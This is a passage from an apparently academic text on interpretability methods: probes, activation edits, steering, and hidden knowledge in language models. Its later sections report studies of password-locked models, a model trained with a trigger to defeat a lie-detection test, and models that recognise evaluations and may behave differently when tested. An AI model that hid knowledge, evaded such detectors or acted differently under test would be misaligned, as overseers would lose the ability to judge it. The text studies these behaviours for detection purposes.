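The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs across the board.

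Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board, the disc colours or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

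Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy of the network on games that never began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. When they tested this copy on games with every opening, its top choice of move was illegal 0.02% of the time, so the network had not simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of the squares at every layer, not much better than they did on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 25% on the random one.

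The probe's success doesn't show that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a powerful probe could learn the rules and compute the board from the moves itself, much like the probe with an atlas. The poor results on the random network make this less likely, but Othello-GPT could still compute the board and never use it.

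Li and colleagues edited the network's internal representation of the board. They chose one disc in an unfinished game to change from black to white, or the reverse. They left the list of moves unchanged and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the new colour. Editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also take in unedited information from earlier positions in the move sequence. They therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last.

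If the network uses this internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's eight most probable moves. They counted one error for each illegal move among the eight and one for each legal move missing from them, so each wrong move counted twice. Across 1,000 edited games, the average was 0.12 errors, or about six wrong moves per 100 games. The network's unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the edited boards.

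In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. These cases are the most convincing, because the network could not have learned the legal moves on such a board from any game.

The linear probes' failure depended on the labels they were trained to predict. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from about 75% with the labels "black", "white" and "empty" to as much as 99.6% with "mine", "yours" and "empty". A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights after every move. The rules are the same for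 both players, so the network only needs to represent whose disc is whose, even though people naturally describe the board by colour.

Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's representation of the board with one addition per layer once they had the right directions. To change an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square.

| Edit to the internal board | Errors with the edit | Errors without it |
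|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, possible board (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Change a disc's colour, impossible board (Li and colleagues) | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Change a disc's owner by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Remove a disc by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Change a disc's owner in the second half of a game (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.11 | 1.99 |

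The last row needs a qualification because, in the second half of a game, the network often had the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may use a simpler method that doesn't need the whole board. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, or that it computes a rough answer early and uses the board to correct it. A successful edit shows that the network can use a state, but its output may still depend largely on other states.

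This may partly explain why Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about networks trained on Othello, which often produced the wrong board but got the legal moves right. The two findings also conflict less than they seem to, because a probe that classifies 99.6% of squares correctly, with independent errors, will still get at least one of the 64 squares wrong on about 23% of boards.

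In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later recovered the board from seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral, with up to 99% accuracy. This is more evidence that such networks encode the board, but the edits remain the main evidence that one of them uses it.

### Four conditions for representing something

Philosophers have used the Othello experiments to argue that language models have representations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a system's internal state to represent a feature, but leaves open whether all four are necessary.

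| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | R carries information about z | Train a probe to read z from R |
| Exploitability | The system is able to use that information | Check that a small, simple probe can read it |
| Behaviour | Using the information lets the system behave robustly in ways related to z | Change R and see whether that behaviour changes to match |
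| Role | R is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour | Change or erase R and see whether that behaviour, and not some other, is affected |

Yetman explains the conditions with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, but someone who could only use it to soak up spilled milk couldn't exploit that information. The map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because its owner doesn't use that information to find the way.

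The probe has to be simple because a complex one might extract information that the network can't. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If someone very clever can follow the clues, you still might not be able to, but if a child can, you probably can too. To illustrate the last condition, suppose researchers erase a state that seems to encode parts of speech. If the model then has trouble telling dogs from horses but no trouble with grammar, the state doesn't have the role they thought.

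One state may also encode two properties, so that an edit meant for one changes the other. To check for this, Jacqueline Harding proposes running probes for the other property before and after the edit. If their predictions stay the same, the edit has not changed that property.

Unlike Millière and Buckner, Yetman does not require a representation to be capable of error. Yetman argues that misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain failure, because a map that is right about Toronto's highways and wrong about everything else still serves a driver who stays on the highways. The example shows that a map's mistakes can be harmless, but not that a map could represent streets without being able to be wrong about them. Dropping the error requirement also makes it harder to say what a state is about, since we can only call a state mistaken once we have decided what it should have matched. Yetman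 takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

### How specific the Golden Gate Bridge feature is

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues looked for such states in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a second network to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features. Templeton and colleagues found millions of them, including one that seemed to correspond to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses this feature to explain how researchers work out what a feature corresponds to.

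The feature was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, including in other languages and in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and it also responded to photographs of the bridge. A feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks would respond to all of these too, so the researchers tested the feature's specificity by looking at everything that activated it. Other bridges and other sights in San Francisco sometimes activated it weakly, but it was strongly active only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present.

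They then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked the altered model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", whereas the ordinary model had said it had no physical form. In other conversations, the altered model kept returning to the bridge whatever the topic.

The feature clearly affects what the model writes, and the effect is related to the bridge. But the experiment set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, far outside anything the model meets in ordinary use, so it is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it usually does. Evidence that the feature is specific to the bridge also rules out only the alternatives that researchers think to compare it with. Beckmann and Queloz mention a sceptic's reply that any model that predicts text well will have states that correlate with whatever produced the text. A state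 that corresponds only to this bridge might still be about a way of talking, or a pattern shared by words and pictures, rather than the bridge itself.

### Edits that work through an unused route

Even a successful edit can mislead researchers about what the network normally does. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this with a network that has three internal units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always 0, so the network returns x through the third unit.

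Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. The units are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. Copying only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Copying only the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Copying only the second changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs.

Now suppose we patch along the direction that points equally towards the first and second units. The patch changes the activations only along that direction, by as much as the two runs differ along it. Here it adds 2 to each of the two units, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Neither unit affects the output in normal use, even though the result makes it look as if we have found where the network stores its input. The output changes because the runs differ in the first unit and the patch carries that difference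 over to the second, which the network never otherwise uses.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. When a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", partly by using information about which name came first. The researchers looked for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name when they patched it from a sentence with the names in the other order. They searched in a block of neurons that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference was reversed on average.

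| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

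Patching one direction in the block had a large effect, but patching the whole block, including that direction, slightly helped the model get the answer right. Removing the part of the direction that could not influence the output also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Illusions of the first kind are probably common, because the block has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later.

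This also helps explain why editing facts in GPT-J worked about as well in parts of the network where the fact did not seem to be stored as in parts where it did. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can activate a pathway the network was not using, so its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

Researchers disagree about how much the illusion matters. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe another interpretation, in which the block contains two opposing signals that normally cancel out and the patch changes only one. *Whose Effect Is It?* argues that under either interpretation the network doesn't produce the effect by itself, and uses patches of the whole state as a check. It also notes that patching even the good direction had a larger effect than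 patching the whole residual stream, so effect size is an unreliable guide to how much the network normally relies on a direction.

The Othello edits are less open to this objection. Li's and Nanda's teams both edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. After the edits, the network produced a nearly perfect list of legal moves for each new board. It is hard to see how a route the network doesn't normally use could produce such accurate lists for thousands of different positions.

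### Directions that have the opposite effect

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many directions along which a model's activations lie further when a concept is present, but pushing them further produces less of the concept. Researchers often assume it will produce more. The paper studied attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, in three language models. For each of five concepts, including truthfulness and a preference for wealth, Torop and colleagues subtracted a head's average activation without the concept from its average with it, then steered along the result.

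In Qwen 2.5 14B, one such direction detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUC of 0.97. Adding it made the model choose fewer such answers, and subtracting it made the model choose more. Torop and colleagues found three inverted directions for every combination of model and concept, 45 in all. They had searched for the clearest cases, so the number doesn't measure how common inversion is. But when they took a popular steering method and reversed the sign of the directions that seemed inverted, it worked better in 27 of 30 experiments.

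The researchers could usually identify an inverted direction without having the model write anything, because adding it shifted later heads that also detected the concept as if the concept were absent. They don't claim that this explains the inversion. One possible explanation is that some heads work like the sensor in a thermostat. The sensor reads high when the room is warm, but artificially raising the reading turns the heating off and makes the room colder, even though the sensor still measures temperature. A state with a reversed effect can therefore still be related to the concept, but the reversal does rule out the simple view that increasing the state makes the model produce the concept.

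A direction can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a direction built to make a small Gemma model favour correct answers. It actually favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. If it had been tested only on questions the model tended to get right, it would have looked like a direction for truth.

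### A detector of exam layout

Suppose a model adds a safety warning to its answers when a prompt is part of a test, and researchers want to know whether the model represents the prompt as a test. They collect 1,000 prompts, half of them from tests. Lettered options from A to D appear in 475 of the 500 test prompts and 25 of the 500 ordinary ones. The model has an internal state, L, that is 1 when a prompt has lettered options and 0 otherwise, and L causes the warnings.

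L only detects lettered options, but the researchers could easily conclude that it is the model's representation of being tested. A probe trained to recognise tests will find L and classify 950 of the 1,000 prompts correctly. When the researchers erase L, the model treats tests like any other prompt. When they steer L up, the model responds to a request for a soup recipe with a safety warning. Patching L from a test prompt into an ordinary one also produces the warning. L also meets Yetman's four conditions for representing tests, provided that we judge how robust the behaviour is on prompts like these.

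More interventions of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Each one sets L to some value and follows the effects forward to the answer. Later layers receive only L's value, so those effects are the same whatever normally makes L high. But what L is about depends at least partly on what normally makes it high, and setting L by hand bypasses those causes. This is the distality problem again, with the layout as the nearer link in the chain.

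The researchers need to vary the layout and the fact separately and read L each time.

| Prompt | Lettered options | Part of a test | L if it detects layout | L if it tracks tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question from a published exam for models | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| A quiz that a teacher wants proofread | Yes | No | High | Low |
| A staged request to sort a fictional company's email | No | Yes | Low | High |
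| A real request to sort email | No | No | Low | Low |

Only the middle two rows can distinguish between the explanations. The model needs some other evidence in each, as with the water and the vinegar. This could be the teacher's note about her class, or details in the email that no real company would include.

If L is high for the teacher's quiz, L may still be about tests, and the model may have mistaken the quiz for a test of itself. To check this, the researchers can add a sentence saying that the questions are not testing the model, and read L again after it. If L falls although the lettered options are still there, the first high reading probably came from the model's mistake. If L stays high, it is about the layout. The word "test" could itself be a cue, so the researchers should also try a sentence saying that the questions *are* testing the model, which should not lower L.

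If L passes, the researchers can return to interventions and check whether the state they have been reading affects the answer. They could tell the model in the prompt that messages with a green header come from people testing it, a sign it can't have learned in training. If L rises for an email with a green header, and patching L from that run into a run on ordinary email makes the model give the warning, then the same state responds to both old and new signs and affects the answer in the same way. As with the kangaroo rat, a critic could still say that L is about a list of signs, but the only thing those signs have in common is that they are signs of a test.

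This test can't be run on Othello-GPT because the list of moves completely determines the board, so nobody can change the board while keeping the moves the same. The edits show convincingly that the network uses a state that matches the board, but no game of Othello could show whether that state represents discs on a board or only a useful summary of the moves.

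## Comparisons of what a model represents with what it answers

Besides changing a model's internal states, researchers can compare what a probe reads from them with the model's answers. When the probe is more accurate, they often conclude that the model knows more than its answers show.

### Right answers that models do not give

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right. The probes worked best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For trivia questions answered by Mistral 7B Instruct, the probes had an AUC of 0.85 at those tokens and 0.71 at the end of the reply.

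The researchers then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose one of the answers. In some cases, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer, or gave a right and a wrong one about equally often. The probes worked less well on new kinds of task. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten data sets and tested it on another, it rarely beat a method that used only the probabilities of the model's output tokens.

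In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure the difference between what a model represents and what it answers. They score many right and wrong answers to a question and measure knowledge as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, much like an AUC for a single question. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its internal states ranks the answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

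The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the right answer if it never came up. The internal score came from a probe trained on other questions. They compared this score with the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was right. The probe did better than all three in every test. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). It was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

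The table shows six of Gemma's answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
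| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but a probe of its internal states ranked that correct answer above every wrong one. The same happened on 9% of the questions. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as perfect knowledge that the model fails to express.

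"Perfect" is a strong word for this result. The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5, so it would have rejected all six answers if it had judged them one at a time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, or to 32.0% when the right answer was always among the candidates. The definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible score based on output probabilities, but the researchers tried only three.

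### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked how much of such a gap requires access to a model's internal states. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change, usually to whether the sentence was positive or negative. The model always answered YES, so its accuracy was 50%.

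The researchers trained a linear probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe's AUC was 0.96, which on its own looks like clear evidence of hidden knowledge.

Next they looked at the model's answer score, which is the last quantity it computes before answering:

score = log (P(YES) / P(NO))

The model answers YES when the score is above 0. All 1,200 scores were above 0, so it answered YES every time, but valid conclusions tended to score higher than invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. Most of the information the probe could detect had therefore reached the model's output, and was lost only when the score was converted to YES or NO.

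Suppose that two valid conclusions score 5 and 4, and two invalid ones score 3 and 2. With a threshold of 0, the model answers YES to all four. Raising the threshold to 3.5 makes all four answers correct without changing any scores. Villuri and colleagues adjusted the threshold for the real scores, choosing it using 29 structures and applying it to the thirtieth. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the middle score as the threshold worked just as well.

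Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy about as much as moving the threshold did, and for much the same reason. The examples moved the average score from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly on it, but kept the conclusions' scores in roughly the same order. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90%, more than moving the threshold did, so the reasoning probably added new computation.

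The probe picked up more than logical validity. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe could still tell valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.82, presumably because many of the altered sentences sounded implausible. The best evidence that the model used the premises comes from pairs of sentences that had the same words but swapped who did what. On those pairs, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them.

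### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than guessing.

| Diagnosis | Answer scores | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Separate right from wrong | Separates right from wrong | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Close to guessing | Separates right from wrong | Only access to internal states |
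| Absent | Close to guessing | Close to guessing | Neither |

Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic questions was mostly miscalibration. The difference between the probe's AUC and the answer scores' AUC, which measures how much is concealed, was 0.076, and it fell to 0.008 in a related model with 8 billion parameters.

A method that always found hidden knowledge couldn't show whether a model had any, so the researchers also tried a task that the model could hardly do. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as 3 units left and 2 units up, and the model judges whether it ends at a given point. Each wrong endpoint was the right endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the endpoint alone didn't indicate whether it was right. A probe given only the endpoint had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level.

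With four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the answer scores and 0.58 for the linear probe on the full problem, so there was almost no sign of the verdict in either. The model could still hold the information in a more complicated form that a linear probe would miss. With two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer and that some of this did not reach the output.

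The researchers also tested the more usual design, in which a probe predicts whether a model's own answer is right. They had models write the conclusions and recorded ten visible features of each, such as its length and whether it was complete. For a model with 4 billion weights, these features predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could have spotted many of the errors from the text alone. When the researchers used keywords instead of careful judgements to decide which conclusions were right, the visible features and the probe scored about the same.

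This is a reason for caution about the experiments by Orgad and colleagues, whose models also wrote freely. But wrong answers to trivia questions are presumably rarely fragments, and nobody has shown that their length distinguishes them from correct ones. The result from Gekhman and colleagues is harder to explain as miscalibration. They measured only how the answers to each question were ranked, and moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. Their comparison also included the probability of "True", which is similar to the answer score that worked well on the logic questions. So some of the gap they found probably does depend on internal states, at least for obscure facts in models of this size.

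### Brunswik's lens and texts written by AI

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgement as looking at the world through a lens made of cues. A reader who wants to know whether a person or an AI wrote a message can't observe the author, so she relies on features such as word choice and punctuation. She may fail because these features don't differ between human and AI texts, or because they differ but she ignores or misinterprets them.

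*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies this lens model to language models by adding a second lens. Cues in the text produce the language model's internal states through the first lens, and those states produce an answer through the second, the readout. A probe shows how well the first lens works, and comparing the probe's result with the answer shows what is lost in the second.

The study used German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries written by people and by AI systems. Two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the AI chat messages. In a preliminary test, they labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI-written, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still separated AI messages from human ones with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so much of its failure looks like miscalibration. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini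 had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which means it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI messages.

The main experiments compared six base models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, with their post-trained versions. Laubrock measured how well they separated the texts by d′, a standard quantity in signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The function z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1, and an AUC below 0.5 gives a negative d′.

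Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper articles and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' answer scores separated them poorly, with many d′ values near 0 and some far below it. The post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.30 on the newspaper articles, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.18.

### Why a threshold cannot reverse the order

An AUC below 0.5 means that in most pairs the invalid conclusion scores higher than the valid one. Miscalibration can't cause this, because a threshold decides only where YES begins and doesn't change the scores. If we exchange the scores in the earlier example, so that the valid conclusions score 3 and 2 and the invalid ones 5 and 4, a threshold below 2 or above 5 gives every conclusion the same answer, and half of the answers are right. Any threshold in between gets fewer right.

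Some cue must therefore push the scores the wrong way. Villuri and colleagues found an extreme example when they asked a 4-billion-weight model to answer A or B instead of YES or NO. With one order of the options, the AUC of its answer scores fell to 0.03. The model had separated the conclusions almost perfectly but swapped the letters, and moving the threshold did not help.

The likely cause of the result on the German texts is a rule that works for some kinds of text and not others. Most of the post-trained models took long words, nouns and a hard-to-read style as signs of AI writing. But the AI systems that wrote the chat messages were told to sound like friends in a group chat, and their messages had fewer of these features than the students' did. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, though the study couldn't test this. A probe trained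 on the newspaper articles also ranked the chats in the wrong order, so features that mark AI writing in one kind of text can mark human writing in another. A model that applied one rule to every text could therefore score below chance on the chats without misreading its own states.

Most of the models also gave nearly every text the same answer, whether a human or an AI had written it. The reversed order appeared in the scores behind those answers, so the models did not routinely label human texts as AI and AI texts as human.

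### Two opposite effects of post-training

Post-training made the authorship judgements worse on average. With the same prompt, the post-trained model had a lower d′ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and d′ fell by an average of 0.34.

Laubrock used activation patching to find where the change took place. On the textbook summaries, the d′ of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after the first stage of post-training. Laubrock then replaced some of the post-trained model's activations at layer 16 with those of the base model. Replacing the activations for the text left d′ at −0.11, while replacing those for the question that followed brought it back to 0.41. So by the middle of the network, the difference lay in how the model used the text to answer the question. In the lower layers, the activations for the text also contributed to the change, so post-training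 had somewhat altered how the model represented the text.

Post-training instead improved some models' answers on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, but the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. They became perfect after the first stage of post-training. The d′ of answers from OLMo 2, another open model, rose from 0.80 to 3.36. Two other base models already judged the statements perfectly.

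Laubrock trained another probe on plain statements and applied it to the negated ones. In the Apertus base model, the probe tended to score false negated statements above true ones (d′ = −1.43), as it would if it detected only whether a city and a country belong together. After post-training, its d′ was 3.05. The base model's answers may have followed the same association.

### A training study with 2,000 labelled examples

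The developers' training data may explain the two effects. For both Apertus and OLMo 2, the data contained thousands of requests to judge whether something was true or false. A search found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text, though it could have missed some with unexpected wording.

To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock trained copies of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some copies were also trained on about 2,000 news texts, each labeled as written by a human or an AI. Some of them got correct labels and others got random ones. The table shows the d′ of the copies' answers after training.

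| Texts judged | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on the correct labels greatly improved the model's judgements of newspaper articles and summaries, even though other AI systems had written them. Probes on the model's activations for the texts themselves worked about as well as before, so the training had mainly changed how the model used its representations to answer.

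The same correct labels made the judgements of chats worse than chance. To find out why, Laubrock fitted a probe to news texts in the untrained base model and applied it to the 300 chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random ones. Training had evidently taught the model to use an existing state that indicated authorship in news, and the model also used it for chats, where it tended to indicate the wrong answer. This doesn't explain why the developers' post-training had lowered d′, because the copies trained only on ordinary conversations showed no such fall.

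### A recognition test for models that hide answers

Psychologists developed the Concealed Information Test for people who, unlike the models discussed so far, have a reason to hide what they know. Investigators might show a suspect six watches, including the stolen one, and measure how much his skin sweats in response to each. If he reacts most strongly to the stolen watch, and to the right item in several other sets, he probably recognises these details. He may still be innocent, since he could have seen the watch on its owner's wrist.

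Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts the test to multiple-choice questions. The method starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, it takes the activations x at the last token of every option and computes

w = average of (x for the right option − mean x for the wrong options)

This gives a direction, w, that distinguishes right options from wrong ones. For a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest along w is the one the model "recognises". In one model, ten questions were enough to find a useful direction. Dingeto calls the method reference-free because it needs no second, honest model, though picking the questions still requires an answer key.

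When a prompt told eight models to give wrong answers, the test found the right option for 70% to 87% of the questions whose answers they knew and 28% to 40% of those whose answers they did not know. Guessing gives about 25%. A model trained to answer well only when the prompt contained a password answered badly without it, but the test still found the right option 93% of the time.

The result was different after unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a model. In Gemma 2 9B, one unlearning method reduced recognition from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. The test can therefore help distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't.

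A steering experiment suggests that the direction has some effect on the answer. Adding it to the activations for a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Dingeto doesn't claim that Gemma needs the direction to recognise an answer.

A strong recognition response doesn't show that a model is trying to deceive anyone. Gemma's states also favoured "Volvo Buses" when it kept writing "BMW", and it had no reason to hide the name. A recognition test could flag both deception and this kind of error without distinguishing them, just as a suspect's skin response doesn't show whether he is lying or has forgotten where he saw the watch.

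A weak response doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge. The test can't distinguish knowledge that unlearning removed from knowledge that was never there, and other researchers have found that a little further training can restore much of what unlearning seemed to remove. Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the test. The model answered 71% of questions correctly when it saw a trigger. Without the trigger, recognition fell to 34%, about the same as for unknown questions, but the model chose the right option only 11% of the time. Guessing would have given 25%, so the model must still have worked out many of the right answers to avoid them.

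### Whether the model or its reader has the knowledge

In many of these experiments, a classifier outside the model reads a fact that the model doesn't put in its answer. Someone could object that the knowledge then belongs to the classifier, or to the researcher who trained it.

One argument for this view is that a model's states contain far too much information for all of it to count as knowledge. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of coloured shapes and asked whether a particular object, such as a blue sphere, was there. Linear probes could read almost everything about the scene from the models' states, including the colours of objects that nobody had asked about. If that were enough for knowledge, a camera would know the colours too, since a classifier can read them from a photograph. The German texts raise the same problem,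 because a program that only counted words could separate human from AI texts as well as the probes did, and nobody would say that the texts knew who had written them.

What a model's activations seem to express also depends on what is used to read them. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to a small language model early in its training. The model's own readout favored "is" as the next word, but the fully trained model's readout, applied to the same activations, favored "are". He and colleagues call information "available" once a probe can decode it, and "natively expressed" once the model's own readout uses it. It would be odd to credit the early model with knowing the right verb just because a later version's readout could make better use of its activations.

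The other side can point out that people often know things they can't say. Someone with a name on the tip of her tongue knows it, and she can show this by picking it out of a list. Memory researchers would say that the name is available to her but not accessible. The probe in the study by Gekhman and colleagues also can't have supplied the missing facts, because it had learned from other questions and a book's title seldom reveals who wrote it. The link between the book and its author must have come from the model's weights, whereas any classifier could have found the colours of the shapes in the picture.

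This is a good reply to the comparison with a camera, but storing a fact is not the same as knowing it. An archive may contain a letter that nobody can find. The woman with the name on the tip of her tongue can usually do something with what she has, such as reject wrong names or recall the first letter. Albert, who thought he was guessing about Queen Elizabeth, at least wrote 1603, whereas a model with hidden knowledge writes something other than the fact it stores.

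It seems best to ask what somebody would have to add before the model could use the fact. Qwen3-0.6B needed only a different threshold or four solved examples, and the examples contained no information about whether the other conclusions followed. It resembles a student who can tell good arguments from bad ones but says yes to everything. The password-locked model needed only its password. In both cases, it is natural to say that the model already knew the fact.

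The models that judged the German texts needed much more training. OLMo 2's answers made almost no use of the internal states that indicated authorship until it had learned from about 2,000 labels. A model can represent the details that distinguish texts by authorship without knowing what those details indicate, so it doesn't follow from what the model knows after training that it knew the same thing before.

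It is unclear whether a model knows an answer that a probe can identify but the model never writes. Testing related facts could help to decide, because Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires a state to guide what the model does. Gekhman and colleagues left such facts out of their tests. Suppose a probe ranks the right author of a novel first, but the model names someone else in all 1,000 attempts. Researchers could ask the model where the novel's author was born and what else that person wrote. If its replies fit the right author, the model is using the fact even though it can't produce the name. If they fit the author it keeps naming, the model isn't using the fact, although the probe can detect it.

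## A case examined with every method: whether models know they are being evaluated

It matters a good deal whether a model uses the fact that someone is testing it. Developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by putting it in staged situations where it could lie, cheat or do harm. They assume it would behave much the same way with real users, but that may be false if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, though it may not be knowledge.

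The cue here is a prompt that looks like a test, such as one with lettered options or an email from a company that seems made up. The fact to be known is that someone is using the prompt to test the model. Either can occur without the other, as with the teacher's quiz and the staged email in the earlier example.

### Why the difference matters for safety tests

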